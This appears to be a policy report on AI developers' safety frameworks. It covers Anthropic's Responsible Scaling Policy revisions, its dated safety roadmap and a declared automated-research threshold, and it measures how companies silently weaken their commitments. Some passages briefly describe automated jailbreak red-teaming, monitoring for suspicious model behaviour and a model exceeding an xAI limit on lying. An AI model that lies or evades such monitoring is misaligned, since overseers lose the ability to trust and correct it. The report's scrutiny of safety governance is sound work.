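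Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to the world depends on every leading developer, so a pause by one might only hand the lead to companies with weaker protections. The company that paused would also lose influence and the ability to do safety research on the best models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the policy, Anthropic says that this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

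The old policy already allowed for reckless competitors, though. Williams and Freund find an escape clause in the first version that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The second version broadened the clause to cover a competitor about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic could therefore have waited until a competitor triggered the clause and then invoked it publicly.

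Anthropic's other argument better explains why it did not want to wait. Under the old rules, if Anthropic declared that a model had crossed a high threshold, it would have had to adopt very expensive protections or pause. That gave it an incentive to conclude that the model was still below the threshold, which could mislead everyone about the risk. A calendar deadline doesn't create this incentive, because a company cannot dispute that the date has arrived, even if it misses the deadline.

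Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, made this incentive a large part of his defence. In his view, the old policy worked when its demands were ambitious but achievable. The ASL-3 rules made many parts of the company cooperate on defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), and he believes those defences would not have been as robust without the rules. But the company's leaders thought a model might well need protection from state-backed attackers within about two years. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve this in time without effectively pausing development, possibly for years. Staff therefore faced pressure to interpret the thresholds and the required protections in ways that avoided a pause.

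He also disputes that there is a clear line at which a company should stop. Nine months after it applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk from novices making biological weapons was either high or low. He thinks a company that paused on such evidence would look alarmist and encourage its competitors. He doesn't rule out a future pause, but he thinks nobody can yet specify in advance when one would be wise. He regrets that the original RSP gave such a strong impression of a unilateral promise.

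The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Obsolete had asked in 2025 what a commitment means if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company could not change the policy on a whim, since the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must propose changes and the board must approve them after consulting the Trust. This procedure rules out careless changes, but it doesn't prevent the company from removing a duty because it has become burdensome, which is when outsiders most need the company to honor it.

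Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first but became more positive after studying the details. They accept the collective-action argument and had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They would rather the company state honestly what it will do than make a promise it would abandon under pressure. They also value the new Risk Reports, which cover powerful models the company uses only internally, and the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of non-binding goals.

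They still think dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because such a release will now attract less criticism. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reporting. Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. It could have replaced the pause with firm promises that a competitor's behaviour would not undermine, such as minimum staffing for safety work.

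That last criticism is the most persuasive. The incentive problem is a good reason to change what happens when a model crosses a threshold, and perhaps to let someone outside the company decide when one has. Version 3.0 made the consequences much milder and left the decision with Anthropic.

### The threshold met in November 2026

Nine months later, Anthropic announced in a filing for its public share offering that it had met one of its thresholds. The threshold concerns AI that automates AI research, which could make every other danger arrive sooner. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the filing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its progress until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November, it stated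 that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

The policy allows this because the threshold can be met in two ways. The first requires models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company said its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem close to doing so. The second requires that Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, that automated research plausibly explains much of the increase, and that the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

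Double the normal rate means as much progress in one year as the company would otherwise make in two. In Anthropic's example, normal progress is equivalent to multiplying effective compute by nine each year. Two such years multiply it by 81, so the threshold requires an 81-fold gain in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity might not be enough, because twice the research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

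Outsiders could hardly have determined on their own when Anthropic crossed this line. In its August report, the company said the acceleration was less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures, according to Zinner. That is so close to two that a small change in the estimate of normal progress would change whether the threshold had been crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

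Anthropic also gave the evaluators extensive non-public data for a wider study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public therefore cannot check the forecasts behind the company's declaration that the trigger has been met.

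Under version 3.4, meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to five measures:

- complete ambitious "moonshot" research projects on securing its models against the best-resourced attackers;
- record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models;
- assess its models' behaviour systematically, including by examining their internal workings;
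- become better at finding jailbreaks than all the outsiders in its established reward programmes combined;
- report on all this in its Risk Reports, with review by at least one independent expert.

Anthropic had already launched the security projects by April 2026, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed the jailbreak goal on 6 October. But the RSP sets no deadline for finishing any of the five after the threshold is met, so Anthropic cannot be late under the policy. In the November filing, Anthropic said only that it was "evaluating the implications" and that further reports would follow. When Anthropic updated its RSP web page on 2 December, version 3.4 was still the current policy.

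Under the policy's one related time limit, Anthropic must publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed. Anthropic met the threshold through its November statement, which was about expected progress and did not identify a model, so it probably did not start the 30 days.

The old policy would have required much more at a comparable point. Version 2.1 had a threshold for models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress, and Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 used Anthropic's earlier working definition of that threshold. A model that crossed it would have needed at least ASL-4 security, and Anthropic expected to have to make a formal argument that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Anthropic said that no current model had brought the company over the threshold, so these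 requirements might not have applied in November 2026 either, but they would have given the company a strong reason not to expect the threshold to be crossed soon.

The announcement therefore somewhat supports Karnofsky's argument, because Anthropic declared a high threshold met once doing so no longer had major consequences for the company. But Anthropic also had other reasons to be candid, since METR had published its two assessments five days earlier, and a company selling shares can face legal claims if it misleads investors about a known risk.

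Version 3.4 still requires Anthropic to delay a model if the company has built or is about to build one past this threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The company warns that it will often lack the information to know whether such conditions apply.

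## Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and began publishing the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with calendar dates. The company archives the earlier wording of each goal and reports how it turned out, which is unusual. Anyone can therefore compare the goals with Anthropic's account of the results. Outsiders judging OpenAI's 20% pledge had to rely on anonymous staff and a letter to senators.

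Anthropic had set twelve dated goals by 5 December 2026. By its own account, it finished five on time and a sixth after moving the deadline by four and a half months. It retired a seventh with parts unfinished. The other five are due between 15 December 2026 and 1 July 2027.

### Public goals as a "forcing function"

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to maintain a roadmap and report on its progress, but calls the roadmap's goals "not hard commitments but rather public goals". This report still counts them as commitments because Anthropic has said publicly that it will do these things. Many of the goals are firmly worded ("we will complete", "we will develop"), which puts them on the top rung of Zhu's ladder despite the general disclaimer.

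Anthropic publishes the goals as a "forcing function", a pressure to do work that people would otherwise put off. Many of the goals need several departments to cooperate, and the work can conflict with the company's immediate commercial needs. OpenAI's Superalignment team lost such conflicts whenever it asked for extra chips. A public goal with a date gives safety staff something to cite when another team wants the same engineers.

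Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, expects ordinary workplace motives to push the company to meet its goals. Missing one would embarrass the company, annoy its leaders, and affect performance reviews. He concedes that this pressure is weaker than the old threat of having to stop training new models, but he thinks more realistic goals may make up for it, much as a runner goes faster chasing a personal best than a world record.

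Anthropic cites its ASL-3 protections as evidence that public goals work. However, a capability threshold rather than a date triggered them, and Anthropic could not release the model until they were in place. Their success is therefore better evidence for setting a condition for release than for setting a deadline with no penalty. Karnofsky would disagree, since he believes most of the pressure came from everyone at the company knowing that its leaders had publicly backed the goal. If he is right, the roadmap could create much of the same pressure.

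The blogger thezvi was more sceptical when the roadmap appeared, calling the new policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. Anthropic can change the contents at any time, so outsiders have to trust it. The company's main assurance is that it will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because it could not achieve it. That leaves it free to weaken or postpone a goal for any other reason, such as a change in priorities.

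### The seven goals that have ended

The table combines the entries in *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of former wordings, with the updates on the roadmap. Dates are in 2026 unless otherwise marked.

| Goal | Date set | Target | Stated confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on data retention | 19 February | 1 April | High | Done 29 March |
| Choose and begin one to three experimental security projects | 19 February | 1 April | High | Two begun; recorded 2 April |
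| Publish a roadmap for policymakers | 19 February | 1 July | None given | Document dated June; recorded 8 July |
| Study how to work in isolated, highly secure environments (Phase 1) | 2 April | 15 May, moved to 30 September | None given | "Broadly achieved", without the physical controls |
| Build a prototype that verifies which model produced an output | 2 April | 30 September | None given | Achieved |
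| Make checks on Claude's alignment more systematic | 19 February | 1 October | High for some parts, moderate for others | Retired 19 October, partly done |
| Automate red-teaming so that it outperforms outside jailbreak hunters | 19 February | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | Done 6 October |

Anthropic recorded the start of the security projects one day after the target date but did not say when they began. That same day, it posted the result of the data-retention report, which it had finished four days earlier. Since its records evidently lag behind the work, the projects probably began on time, and a day's delay would hardly matter anyway.

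One of the two security projects explored how Anthropic would work under extreme security, for example on networks cut off from the internet. The first phase, due on 15 May, was to list the components needed and make a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. On 5 May, Anthropic moved the deadline to 30 September because it wanted the same people to speed up a broader programme of security improvements, which it expected to do more for safety. It had also become sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years.

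That explanation is reasonable, and Anthropic gave it before the deadline passed. Still, the date did little to constrain the company when other work seemed more useful. Anthropic postponed work due within days in favour of the broader programme, another roadmap goal due more than a year later, in July 2027.

In October, Anthropic reported that it had built a prototype of the secure environment, tested how much it would slow researchers down, and listed the necessary controls. It had not concentrated on the matching physical security, but physical controls were part of the project as a whole and not clearly part of Phase 1. Anthropic now plans to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future", although it had doubted in May that isolated networks were practical. The company met this goal 138 days late, counting from the original date.

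The roadmap's May version gave the new target as 15 September at the top of the list. In July Anthropic changed this to 30 September, calling the earlier date a typo. The dated log supports that explanation, because its 5 May entry already gave 30 September. Without the log, the correction would have looked like a second extension.

The other security project, inference verification, aimed to show that a given output came from a particular set of model weights. Such a check could expose attackers who secretly altered a model after training. Anthropic says its prototype works on the systems that serve its models, and that while building it the company began digitally signing all internal traffic of model outputs. The signing has already caught one rare, harmless fault.

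The goal originally promised a way to "provably" sign outputs. Anthropic has since renamed the technique "inference verification", because it thinks there are several ways to get high assurance and the old name suggested too narrow an approach. The change may be sensible, but it also makes success easier to claim. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page lists a research post on progress in provable inference, which outsiders can examine.

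Anthropic (2026) published the Advanced AI Framework to meet its policy goal, a set of "ambitious" proposals for managing AI risks globally. The framework proposes that the largest developers test their models for catastrophic risks, publish a risk report at least every six months and bring in independent evaluators. Anyone can read the document, so this is one of the easiest results to check, but whether it matches the original goal is less clear. The framework is written mainly for the US federal government, and it offers a range of options on the hardest question, how to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, without choosing one. It still seems fair to count the goal as kept, because the framework contains substantial proposals and suggests that other countries adapt them.

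**Automated red-teaming.** Anthropic wanted an internal method that could get past its filters for chemical and biological weapons content at least as well as all the participants in its jailbreak reward scheme combined. Anthropic says it tested its automated system on eight questions from the scheme against each of three generations of filters. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the human effort had taken weeks to months.

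This is the most impressive result on the list, and Anthropic achieved it 87 days early. However, the test didn't quite match the goal, because the comparison used only the biological weapons filters, and beating the best entry on each question doesn't show that the system finds everything that hundreds of people would find between them. Anthropic judges its findings more substantial overall, but when it declared the goal complete, it had only promised a more detailed post, with no date.

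**The alignment goal.** This goal concerned Claude's Constitution, Anthropic's published description of how it wants its models to behave. It had several parts, and the company reported different results for each:

- It kept the public Constitution up to date.
- It assessed its models' behaviour against the Constitution and reported the results.
- It used interpretability research, which examines a model's internal workings, in those assessments.
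- It tested its own alignment arguments with deliberately misaligned models, but less extensively than it had intended.
- It checked a sample of its training data for conflicts with the Constitution, then stopped doing so routinely because the checks found nothing that its existing reviews had missed.

Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October, 18 days after it was due. Its reason for dropping the data checks is good, assuming the checks could find problems. It gave no reason for doing less testing than planned.

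In July, Anthropic had already loosened another commitment, its promise to update the public Constitution within 90 days of a relevant internal change. Under the new wording, the 90 days start when Anthropic deploys a model trained on the changed version, which could be months later. Anthropic described this as clarifying the language. The new trigger is more precise, but it also gives the company more time.

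### Counting the results

The two dated goals that Anthropic did not keep on time show how much a fulfilment rate depends on its denominator.

| What is counted, as of 5 December 2026 | Kept | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve goals, kept on time or early | 5 of 12 | 42% |
| Goals originally due by now, kept on time | 4 of 6 | 67% |
| Goals whose current dates have passed, kept by those dates | 5 of 6 | 83% |

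As in the earlier invented example, the middle rate best measures whether the company kept to its dates. The 83% includes the isolated-environment study, which met only its new deadline.

The strict rate of 67% excludes automated red-teaming because its deadline has not arrived. This seems harsh, since Anthropic finished that goal early, and including it would raise the rate to five of seven, or 71%. If Anthropic began its security projects a day late, the strict rate falls to three of six, or 50%. There are so few goals that one debatable case can change the result by 17 percentage points.

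Splitting goals into parts affects the on-time rate less here than it might have. If the five parts of the alignment goal were counted separately, Anthropic would have kept seven of ten due commitments on time, or 70%.

The effect of the moved deadline was clearest during the summer. On 1 August, Anthropic had met three of the four goals whose original deadlines had passed, and all three whose current deadlines had passed. For more than four months, the company could truthfully have claimed a perfect record on its current deadlines.

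### Stated confidence and easy dates

Anthropic said how confident it was about some of the goals when it set them. Those statements allow a rough test of the selection explanation, which is that companies mostly put dates on work they already expect to finish.

The two goals that Anthropic was "highly confident" about as a whole were to write an internal report and to start at least one research project. Both were due within six weeks, depended only on Anthropic's own staff, and were easy to complete. A company can start a research project whenever it likes, for example. Missing either goal would have been surprising, so meeting them is little evidence that Anthropic can meet a difficult deadline.

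Easy goals can still be useful as steps towards harder ones. Anthropic described both its first security goal and its data-retention report as a "jumping-off point" for setting further goals. The security goal led to two harder goals with dates, but the report led to no further dated goal.

The selection explanation fits the red-teaming goal less well. Anthropic had only moderate confidence in that goal and warned that progress on the research might be hard to predict, but it finished almost three months early. The public goal may have led the company to put more effort into the work, or the target may have been generous. AI capabilities also improved quickly during 2026, which would have made an automated attacker easier to build.

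The confidence ratings were less informative within the alignment goal. Anthropic had high confidence in the parts of its assessments that did not use interpretability, and moderate confidence in those that did. It reports that interpretability became an important part of the assessments. The testing with misaligned models, which the high rating covered, fell short. Anthropic had warned at the start that it would need to do more of this testing, so the high rating was probably too optimistic about it.

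Anthropic met both goals in which it had expressed high confidence and the one in which it had expressed moderate confidence. It gave no confidence rating for the goal whose deadline it moved. These are too few goals to tell whether Anthropic is more likely to meet the ones it rates higher. If it gave numerical probabilities, outsiders could check after a few dozen goals whether it had met about 90% of those it rated at 90%.

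The roadmap has a more basic weakness as evidence that deadlines work. Anthropic chose goals that were "ambitious, yet achievable", and Karnofsky says staff asked the people who would do the work whether they thought it was possible. That is a sensible way to plan, but it means Anthropic would probably meet most of its deadlines whether or not setting them had any effect.

The timing gives some support to the idea that people were working towards the dates. Anthropic finished the data-retention report three days before its deadline and dated its policy framework to the month before it was due. Its archive lists both security projects as completed on 30 September, the day of their deadline. This resembles the rush of frameworks before the Paris summit. But when research is loosely defined, a company can also stop on the due date and call whatever it has a prototype, so the dates may have determined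 when Anthropic declared the projects complete more than how much it accomplished.

Unlike OpenAI's promises, these goals show no clear link between a longer deadline and failure. Anthropic moved the isolated-environment study, which had a six-week deadline, but finished red-teaming early after allowing more than ten months for it.

### The date Anthropic chose not to set

After finishing its data-retention report, Anthropic had until 11 May to publish a new goal on the subject or announce that it would not. On 5 May it announced that it would not. This kept the promise, as either choice would have if made public by the deadline.

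Many business customers want "zero data retention" for privacy, which means Anthropic does not keep their conversations with its models. Without those records, the company finds it harder to spot misuse. In May, Anthropic said it had begun a major project to improve its retention practices for some future models. It saw no benefit in another dated goal, because "other internal processes will provide adequate forcing functions."

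Anthropic promised to explain its thinking publicly, without saying when. Almost four months later, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a system that uses cloud infrastructure controlled by the customer to store the data needed to detect misuse. Anthropic had worked on it with more than 100 customers and three large cloud providers, and planned to introduce it in phases "starting later this fall". Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use two of Anthropic's most capable models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, with zero data retention.

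The undated project evidently did not stall. Anthropic had a commercial reason to keep working on it, because customers wanted a solution and the company wanted to sell to them. This is consistent with Anthropic's claim that it was under enough pressure without a date. A less charitable explanation for the missing date is that a project involving so many outside companies was hard to schedule, and a public deadline would have been easy to miss. Until the new system arrives, the safety gap remains open for eligible customers, and outsiders have no firm date after which they can call the project late.

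If Anthropic's explanation is true, it complicates any comparison between dated and undated promises. A company that sets deadlines to force progress would put them on work likely to slip without them, and not on work that customers already demand. Its dated promises could then have a worse record than its undated ones, even if every deadline helped.

Anthropic also acted quickly on another promise that had no deadline. In September 2026 it committed to stronger outside assessment of its models and safety practices, and by 15 October it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It took longer to replace its completed policy goal. It announced on 8 July that it planned to do so, also without setting a deadline, and replaced the goal on 19 October.

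### Who checks the grades

Anthropic writes the goals, decides whether it has met them and chooses how to describe the results. Its verdicts are fairly candid. It volunteered that it had neglected physical security and done less alignment testing than planned, which outsiders could not easily have discovered. But a verdict like "broadly achieved" is hard to challenge without seeing the work, and some of that work, such as the data-retention report, is internal. Of the seven goals that have ended, only the policy roadmap produced a result that the public can judge in full.

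Anthropic has also removed some material from the public roadmap, partly to protect intellectual property and partly to avoid helping attackers. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the complete version contains harder goals or missed targets. All full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the complete version. This is a safeguard against outright false claims because many people could notice one, though they also have reasons not to embarrass the company.

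In its policy proposals, Anthropic argues that when companies evaluate the risks of their models, "Self-assessment is not enough." The same reasoning applies to the grades it gives itself on its roadmap. METR could be well placed to check those grades now that it has deeper access, and Anthropic says METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Those assessments may cover some of the same work, but they measure how dangerous the models are, and a company can miss a deadline without making its models dangerous.

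The roadmap also reflects one company's work over less than ten months. Anthropic presents itself as unusually concerned with safety and designed the list partly to persuade other developers to publish their own, so it has more reason than most to keep its early dates. A company that adopted the same format under pressure from a regulator might do much worse at meeting its dates.

### Goals due by July 2027

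As of 24 November 2026, the roadmap showed no updates after 19 October. It listed five open goals and gave no confidence ratings for them. Three of the goals dated from February, and the two policy goals dated from October.

| Target | Goal |
|---|---|
| 15 December 2026 | Publish a proposal on how governments can support evaluators who work inside AI companies |
| 1 January 2027 | Build a system that investigates attacks using Anthropic's models with little or no human involvement |
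| 1 January 2027 | Move towards central records of all critical AI development work, and use AI to search them for threats |
| 15 January 2027 | Publish a proposal for managing the pace of AI development, or explain why not |
| 1 July 2027 | Complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements |

The policy goals look the easiest to meet. Anthropic set the December goal four days after announcing its arrangement with METR, so it was already working on the subject. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, has since outlined legislation on both embedded evaluators and the pace of development, so much of the thinking behind the proposals presumably exists. The evaluator proposal still has to cover funding, access and independence, which outsiders can check. The January goal is harder to fail, because Anthropic could meet it by explaining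 why it published nothing.

The goals on attack investigations and central records will be a better test of whether Anthropic can meet deadlines for difficult technical work, though they also leave some room for interpretation. The investigation system will at first focus on possible cyberattacks and cover only some products, and a company can "move towards" complete records without completing them.

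Anthropic has expanded its July security goal since February. In October it added the physical security of data centres and the security of the computing platforms it runs on, because it was building more of its own infrastructure, but it kept the same deadline. This is the clearest case of the company making a dated goal more demanding, although Anthropic can decide how much of the longer list counts as a "strong majority".

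The dates also reflect a guess about when the protections will be needed. Anthropic thought AI might automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and expected to have achieved most of its goals by then. Its November announcement about the threshold for automated AI research was based on expected progress, so the January work may still be finished before such models arrive. But the policy requires the central records once Anthropic meets the threshold, and their target date was still seven weeks away.

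Systematic alignment assessments are another of those measures. When Anthropic retired its alignment goal in October, it removed the deadline, but the policy still required the assessments. That requirement took effect three weeks later with the threshold announcement, but Anthropic has no deadline for showing that it has met it.

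## How commitments change between versions of a framework

People usually read only the current version of a company's frontier safety framework, and a company can remove a promise before anyone asks whether it was kept. Anthropic archives the old wording of its roadmap goals, so anyone can see when it moved a deadline or narrowed a goal.

In its first framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" for its model releases. The April 2025 version has only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation. OpenAI left this difference out of its list of twelve changes, so someone who checked the company's conduct against the new version would not know about the earlier, firmer promise.

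Even specialists can overlook a revision. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which collected evidence until 3 June, gives August 2025 as the date of xAI's latest framework. xAI had published a new one on 30 December without describing the changes. The new version made few important changes, so the mistake probably had little effect on xAI's grade, but a larger revision could have been missed the same way.

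### How Zhu measured silent revision

A silent revision is a material change that the company's own account of the new version does not identify. Zhu estimated how common such changes are in four steps:

1. Collect the public versions of the frameworks of twelve developers, along with each company's changelogs and announcements. Seven of the developers had published more than one version, which gave 19 pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu traced twelve pairs in full.
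2. Find what happened to each commitment in the next version, and note any new ones. This produced 710 entries. A commitment that appears in several pairs counts once in each.
3. Decide whether each change is material. A material change alters at least one of six things: the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who acts, how firmly the company is bound, what it discloses, or what follows from a result. Rewording a promise without altering its force doesn't count.
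4. Read only the company's account and ask whether it would tell a reader that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. If so, the company announced the change. If the account mentions the commitment or its general subject but not the direction or substance, the change is partly announced. Otherwise it is silent.

The strict silent revision rate counts partly announced changes as silent, while the lenient rate does not:

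- strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ material changes
- lenient rate = silent ÷ material changes

OpenAI's revision contained 42 material changes. The company announced 18, partly announced 14 and did not mention 10. Its strict rate is (10 + 14) ÷ 42, or 57%, and its lenient rate is 10 ÷ 42, or 24%.

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
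|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 2025 to 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
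| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

For about a third of the changes, companies mentioned the general subject but not what had changed. Microsoft's changelog, for example, mentions "adjusting the update cadence" but not that the company would now review its framework half as often.

Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to about 14,000 words but clearly identified only 28 of the 86 changes. For example, it did not mention that Anthropic had dropped a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. Companies that listed more separate changes tended to have lower strict rates, though eight revisions are too few to measure this well.

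A redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked, shows changes more clearly than a written summary. Anthropic has published one for five of its eight revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest revision. Zhu traced one of the redlined revisions and found that the redline showed all five material changes. Anthropic's written summaries alone would have left two of the five unclear.

xAI revised its framework four times and never published an account of the changes. Zhu gives these revisions no rate because there is nothing to compare with the text, so the overall figures leave out the company that explained the least. xAI made 88 material changes, 34 of them in August 2025 and 44 in June 2026. If all 88 counted as silent, the strict rate would rise to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

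### Which way the changes went

Across all twelve pairs, including xAI's, companies made 306 material changes to existing commitments. Of these, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a non-binding section. Zhu counted a change as weakening if it strengthened a commitment in one respect but weakened it in another. Without these mixed cases, the share is 70%.

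The 75% figure also excludes 173 new commitments. With those included, about 48% of material changes were weakenings or removals. Of the commitments already in the older versions, roughly 43% were weakened or removed, 14% became stronger and 43% stayed equally strong. These counts weight all commitments equally, so dropping one item from a list of tests counts as much as dropping a promise to pause development.

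The largest rewrites left few commitments intact. Nine of the 41 commitments in OpenAI's first framework survived without a material change, as did nine of 69 when Anthropic moved to version 3.0. This is a particular problem for promises that fall due only when a model reaches a certain capability, because the company may rewrite them several times before then.

Companies were also less clear about weakenings than about strengthenings. By the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. By the lenient standard, the figures were 33% and 30%, too close to show a real difference. So companies mentioned the subject of a weakened promise about as often as the subject of a strengthened one, but they were vaguer about how the weakened promise had changed.

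This pattern doesn't show that anyone meant to hide the changes. The people who write a changelog may be more interested in the new measures they have worked on, as Zhu suggests.

### How reliable the rates are

Zhu was the only human coder, and Claude models helped with the first round of coding. To check reliability, two other Claude models recoded a sample of 50 entries. They agreed closely with the final codes on which changes were material, but less on whether the company had announced a change fully or only partly. Agreement on this second question fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

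The lenient rate depends heavily on such judgements. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed entries, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The finding that readers cannot clearly identify most changes is therefore more reliable than any estimate of how many changes were not mentioned at all.

Claude's developer, Anthropic, is also one of the companies in the study. Its two rates, 56% and 67%, are close to the average, so the models' results show no obvious bias towards it. Zhu does not compare these companies with those in other industries, so it is unclear whether 64% is unusually high for corporate policies.

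### Changes to dates, intervals and triggers

Zhu's six kinds of material change include triggers but have no category for dates or intervals, so the study gives no silent revision rate for them. Of the twelve changes it quotes at length, three affect a stated interval and none affects a calendar date. This sample is small and Zhu chose it for illustration, so it doesn't show how common such changes are.

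| Company | Earlier wording | Later wording | What the company's account said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | "Every six months", discuss how to improve the framework | "At least every twelve months" | It was adjusting the schedule to fit regulatory obligations |
| Naver | A goal of having systems "evaluated quarterly", or sooner after a sixfold gain in performance | Assessment before launch and evaluations afterwards, without the quarterly goal | It had replaced a single criterion based on performance |
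| Anthropic | Full tests after a fourfold gain in effective compute or "six months' worth" of other improvements | A Risk Report every three to six months | The new interval, but not that it had dropped the old trigger |

Zhu counts all three as weakenings. That is clearly right for Microsoft and probably for Naver, but more debatable for Anthropic, which replaced a specific trigger for testing with a publication schedule. The schedule may require less testing, but it is easier for outsiders to check.

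Other revisions removed numbers from triggers. Google DeepMind once set a threshold at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The next version changed this to a substantial acceleration "from historical rates". Google said it had "sharpened" its definitions, although this one had become vaguer. The new threshold might be lower or higher than the old one, and it is harder for outsiders to tell when a model has crossed it.

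xAI removed its MASK limit on how often a model may lie, which Grok Code Fast 1 had exceeded. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in just under it at 49%, according to Model Republic. In June 2026 xAI replaced the limit with general criteria for acceptable risk, including an unspecified "margin of security". The old passage also contained its undated plan to add more thresholds, which the replacement that Zhu quotes does not mention.

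### From "will" to "may"

xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were assessing them. In February 2025 xAI had committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" give such experts unredacted versions of its publications. It had also promised to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, which became "may notify". This change removed both the urgency and the obligation, so xAI could no longer be late.

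In the second version of its framework, Google DeepMind said it "will" update its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model's risks are acceptable. In the third, they "may be updated if deemed necessary". The company also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", which makes it harder to tell who approved a decision.

Stelling and colleagues point out that a company could strengthen its internal process while simplifying the public document, so weaker wording may not mean weaker practice. But once a commitment is reworded to say that the company "may" act, the company complies whether or not it does.

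Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, which came with a long public explanation, has been cited as a better example. The company explained why it had made its main change but did not clearly account for two-thirds of the individual changes. This suggests that companies need to publish a list of what changed as well as their reasons.

### Promises to pause development

The most serious revisions concern what a company will do if it cannot make a model safe. Drawing on the opinions of seven outside reviewers, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. The institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, and several of the reviewers share its concerns, as Axios notes. The wording of the frameworks supports the finding for at least three of the companies.

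Anthropic began to soften its promise well before openly dropping it in February 2026. In the second version of its framework, from October 2024, Anthropic said it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if it could not apply the required ASL-3 protections at once, though it kept some duties to pause training. Zhu found no mention of the weaker commitment in Anthropic's account of that revision.

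OpenAI had said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025). Its April 2025 framework allowed it to consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a competitor had already released a similar one. To relax its safeguards in response to a competitor, OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, avoid increasing the overall risk of severe harm, and still have better protections than the competitor. The company announced this change in its changelog. Experts disagreed about the new framework, and several praised OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily.

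Meta said that it had changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The new version still rules out release unless Meta has strong evidence that its safeguards reduce the risk to a moderate level. The revision weakened one of Meta's most important promises but made the document more detailed overall. Meta added 57 commitments, more than any other company in Zhu's study.

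**Google DeepMind** is the least clear case. One of the institute's reviewers said the company had effectively voided its earlier pause commitments. Stelling and colleagues found a new provision that lets Google consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models when deciding whether to release it. The provision makes a release easier to justify, but it doesn't show that Google had abandoned pausing altogether.

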